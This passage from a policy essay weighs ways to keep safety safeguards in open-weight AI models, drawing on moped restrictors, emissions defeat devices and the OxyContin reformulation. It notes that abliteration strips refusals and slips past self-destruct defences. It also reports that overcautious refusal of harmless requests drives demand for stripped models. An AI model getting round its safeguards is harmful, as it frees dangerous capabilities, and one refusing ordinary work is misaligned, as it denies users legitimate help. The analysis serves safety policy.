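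The comparison also fails once the model is in use, because a model can use knowledge that someone puts in its prompt even if that knowledge was filtered out of its training data, whereas a slow moped has to be physically modified to go faster.

### Parts that fail when someone alters them

SEAM, the self-destructing model, uses the same idea as the moped intake that breaks when someone tampers with it. But an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original file. Kuo and colleagues also point out that attackers are likely to try abliteration before fine-tuning because it is so efficient, and abliteration doesn't trigger the self-destruction.

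The forced slowdowns in diesel trucks gave even honest owners a reason to remove the whole system, and safeguards in model weights could have a similar effect. If a model broke down when a hospital fine-tuned it on toxicology, the hospital would probably switch to a model without the safeguard. Making all fine-tuning difficult would repeat the router makers' mistake.

### Showing that removal brings no gain

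In worst-case testing, a developer removes the safeguards from its own model before release and judges the model by what it can do after that tampering. The EPA applied the same principle to carburettors, and the moped directive applied it to electronic limiters. This lesson carries over best because it doesn't depend on the safeguards holding. If the model is safe enough to release without them, it matters much less that someone will remove them.

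One objection is that a moped has a fixed legal speed, whereas the standard OpenAI used for gpt-oss can rise with each release. Another is that test results go out of date, because people find better ways to train and use a model after its release, when its developer can no longer repair it. A developer should therefore leave a wider margin than a vehicle maker needs.

The test also has to come before release, and someone must be able to act on the result. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on its own servers on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, appeared before the weights. Forkast reports that the model helped with offensive operations "without pushback", and that Moonshot published the weights on July 27 anyway.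 The short period of hosted access was a little like type approval, except that a vehicle authority can refuse to approve a design.

Zhipu also delayed releasing the weights of its 320-billion-parameter model GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners. By the end of August, Abliteration.ai was offering a version with the safeguards removed. Such a delay is useful mainly if the testers also remove the safeguards and the developer is willing to keep the weights private.

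### Sellers and hosts

American regulators pursued the sellers of defeat devices because there were far fewer sellers than truck owners. There are even fewer sites that host models, but their rules, like the ban on defeat devices, depend on what a product is for. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker notes that removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove it was designed for any of these.

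A rule that depends on how sellers describe a product mostly leads them to change the description. The site took down the stripped GLM-5.3 that had "for offensive cyber" in its name, but the same account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3 without those words, along with an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Sellers of moped parts used the label "for racing use only" in much the same way.

Action against sellers also has less effect on model files than on physical parts, because copies of a deleted model may remain on thousands of computers. Takedowns can still reduce casual use.

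Rules are easier to enforce against companies that sell access to stripped models, because these companies have servers, customers and payment accounts to lose. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media), reports that models from Abliteration, a company that advertises models without refusals, still don't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The article also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was alarmed that an American company could commercialise dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

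### Inspection by checksum

California's Smog Check uses a checksum to detect changes to a car's software. A company that hosts a model could check its weights the same way, since changing even one weight would change the checksum. An auditor could then confirm that the model answering customers is the one that passed its safety tests. This wouldn't work for a private copy, because its owner doesn't have to submit it for inspection.

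Even for hosted models, the check would have to allow for many legitimate changes, because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes and each version has a different checksum. California can fail any car whose software isn't on its list because relatively few drivers have a good reason to alter theirs. A similar rule for models would catch mostly lawful businesses.

Hosts can also inspect more effectively, because they can see what people do with a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Monitoring use is closer to measuring a truck's exhaust than to checking its software. It can detect misuse of an unmodified model, which would pass a checksum test. The people Anthropic stopped could still have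 moved to an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company would have seen them.

### Fewer reasons to tamper

Refusing fewer harmless requests would remove one motive for stripping safeguards from models, much as fuel injection removed the reason to adjust a carburettor. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin argue in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) that safety training doesn't distinguish between subjects or levels of potential harm, which is a particular nuisance in cybersecurity. Abliteration aims its service at developers frustrated by overcautious models, according to 商傳媒.

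Developers can reduce needless refusals without giving up the necessary ones, though the model may lose some resistance to attacks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares an open model with its predecessor, K2-V2, which resisted attacks more reliably but wrongly refused far more harmless prompts. The newer model still did better than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at refusing directly harmful requests.

Criminals will still want stripped models, but they rely largely on lawful users to write the tools, test the results and report faults. Many of those users would lose interest if the original models answered their questions. The effect might be limited, since it takes only one person to keep publishing stripped models. Some of the demand also comes from people such as Abliteration's customers, who are annoyed with closed models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. A developer of open-weight models can't remove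 that motive by relaxing its own refusals.

### Measuring before regulating

The moped directive took effect without a baseline, and AI regulators are about to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues describe a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in tamper-resistance research. A regulator could establish a baseline by running their common set of attacks on models released before a new rule, then run the same attacks on models released after it.

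That would measure how hard the models are to strip, but not how many people use the stripped versions. For that, hosts could report downloads over time and how soon a stripped version appears after each release. Police and victim-support groups could record whether offenders used an open-weight model, and whether someone had modified it. Even rough figures would be better than the accident statistics Dittmar and colleagues requested from insurers and police, which didn't record whether a vehicle had been modified.

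The objection is that measurement takes time. The moped team wanted six years of spot checks, and a government could wait that long because it could still tighten the rules for the next year's mopeds. A dangerous model released during those six years would remain available. It therefore makes sense to require worst-case tests now, since they also produce data, and to wait for better evidence before requiring expensive defences.

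### What happened when OxyContin became harder to crush

The vehicle data can't show what owners do when they are unable to get past a lock. The data are much better for OxyContin, an American painkiller that its maker redesigned to be hard to tamper with. No law required the redesign, but it is the best-measured example of a popular product becoming tamper-resistant.

The original OxyContin pill released the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people who crushed it got the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced it with a pill that was hard to crush. Some users found ways around the new design, but Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) note in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that these probably took too much time for most people. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey. By the usual measure, the share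 of people who tamper, the new pill was a much clearer success than any moped restrictor.

Many users switched to heroin. Alpert and colleagues compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, heroin deaths were at nearly the same level in both groups and followed the same trend. Afterwards, they rose much faster in the states where misuse had been common. The researchers estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 and had no effect on total overdose deaths.

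In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They looked for the month in which each trend changed and found that heroin deaths began to rise in September 2010, one month after the switch to the new formula. Shipments of seven other opioids did not drop significantly at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

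Evans and colleagues state that each prevented opioid death was replaced by a heroin death. This slightly overstates their evidence, because their test only failed to rule out one-for-one replacement. They divided the states into four groups, and in three of them combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly after the change. The exception was the group where oxycodone use and heroin deaths had both already been high, so displacement did the most damage where heroin was easiest to get.

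A review that Alpert and colleagues cite disputes the main finding because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. They reply that a slow earlier rise doesn't explain such a sharp change in 2010, which seems right.

People still hoped that the new pill would prevent others from starting to misuse opioids, a possibility Alpert raised in an article for the American Economic Association. But in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the states until 2017 and found that those with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine. Total overdose deaths rose too. They think that the new customers helped illegal drug markets grow and adapt. Evaluators who stopped in 2013 would have found no net harm, and those who counted only OxyContin misuse would have reported a success.

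### If only some developers harden their models

Suppose five developers release equally capable open-weight models, and four find a way to make their safeguards impossible to remove. People who want a model without safeguards will use the fifth, so the other developers' work will prevent very little. If the fifth model is instead six months behind, that work delays what these people can do by about six months. The value of protecting only some models therefore depends largely on how capable the best unprotected model is.

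Switching models is much easier than switching from a pill to heroin. A user only has to download a different file, which is available everywhere, whereas heroin was scarce in some states. But people who want a model without safeguards aren't addicted to it, so some who are only mildly interested may give up.

The best available substitutes are good, though assessments differ on how good they are. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model lower, placing its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It also found the model's safeguards and security "mixed". UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.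 The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the gap between a hardened open-weight model and an unprotected one could be smaller. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone who wants a model that can hack can download GLM-5.3 instead. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

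An episode in June 2026 might have shown how readily users switch models. SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts that on June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days later. Anyone who had depended on Anthropic's models for security work had a reason to try GLM-5.2, but there seem to be no figures on how many did.

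Displacement also weakens a developer's reasons to harden a model. The developer alone pays for the work and bears any loss of ability, while users who want a stripped model go to a competitor. A rule that applied to every capable developer would remove this disadvantage. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or European rule would miss the most important substitutes unless it also covered hosts and importers. Buytaert would block a release only if that reduced the danger instead of shifting access to another country or distribution channel. Regulators could apply the same test to a duty to harden models.

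A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws with the stronger closed models. It is much less useful against sexual deepfakes, because people have already downloaded image models that are good enough to make them.
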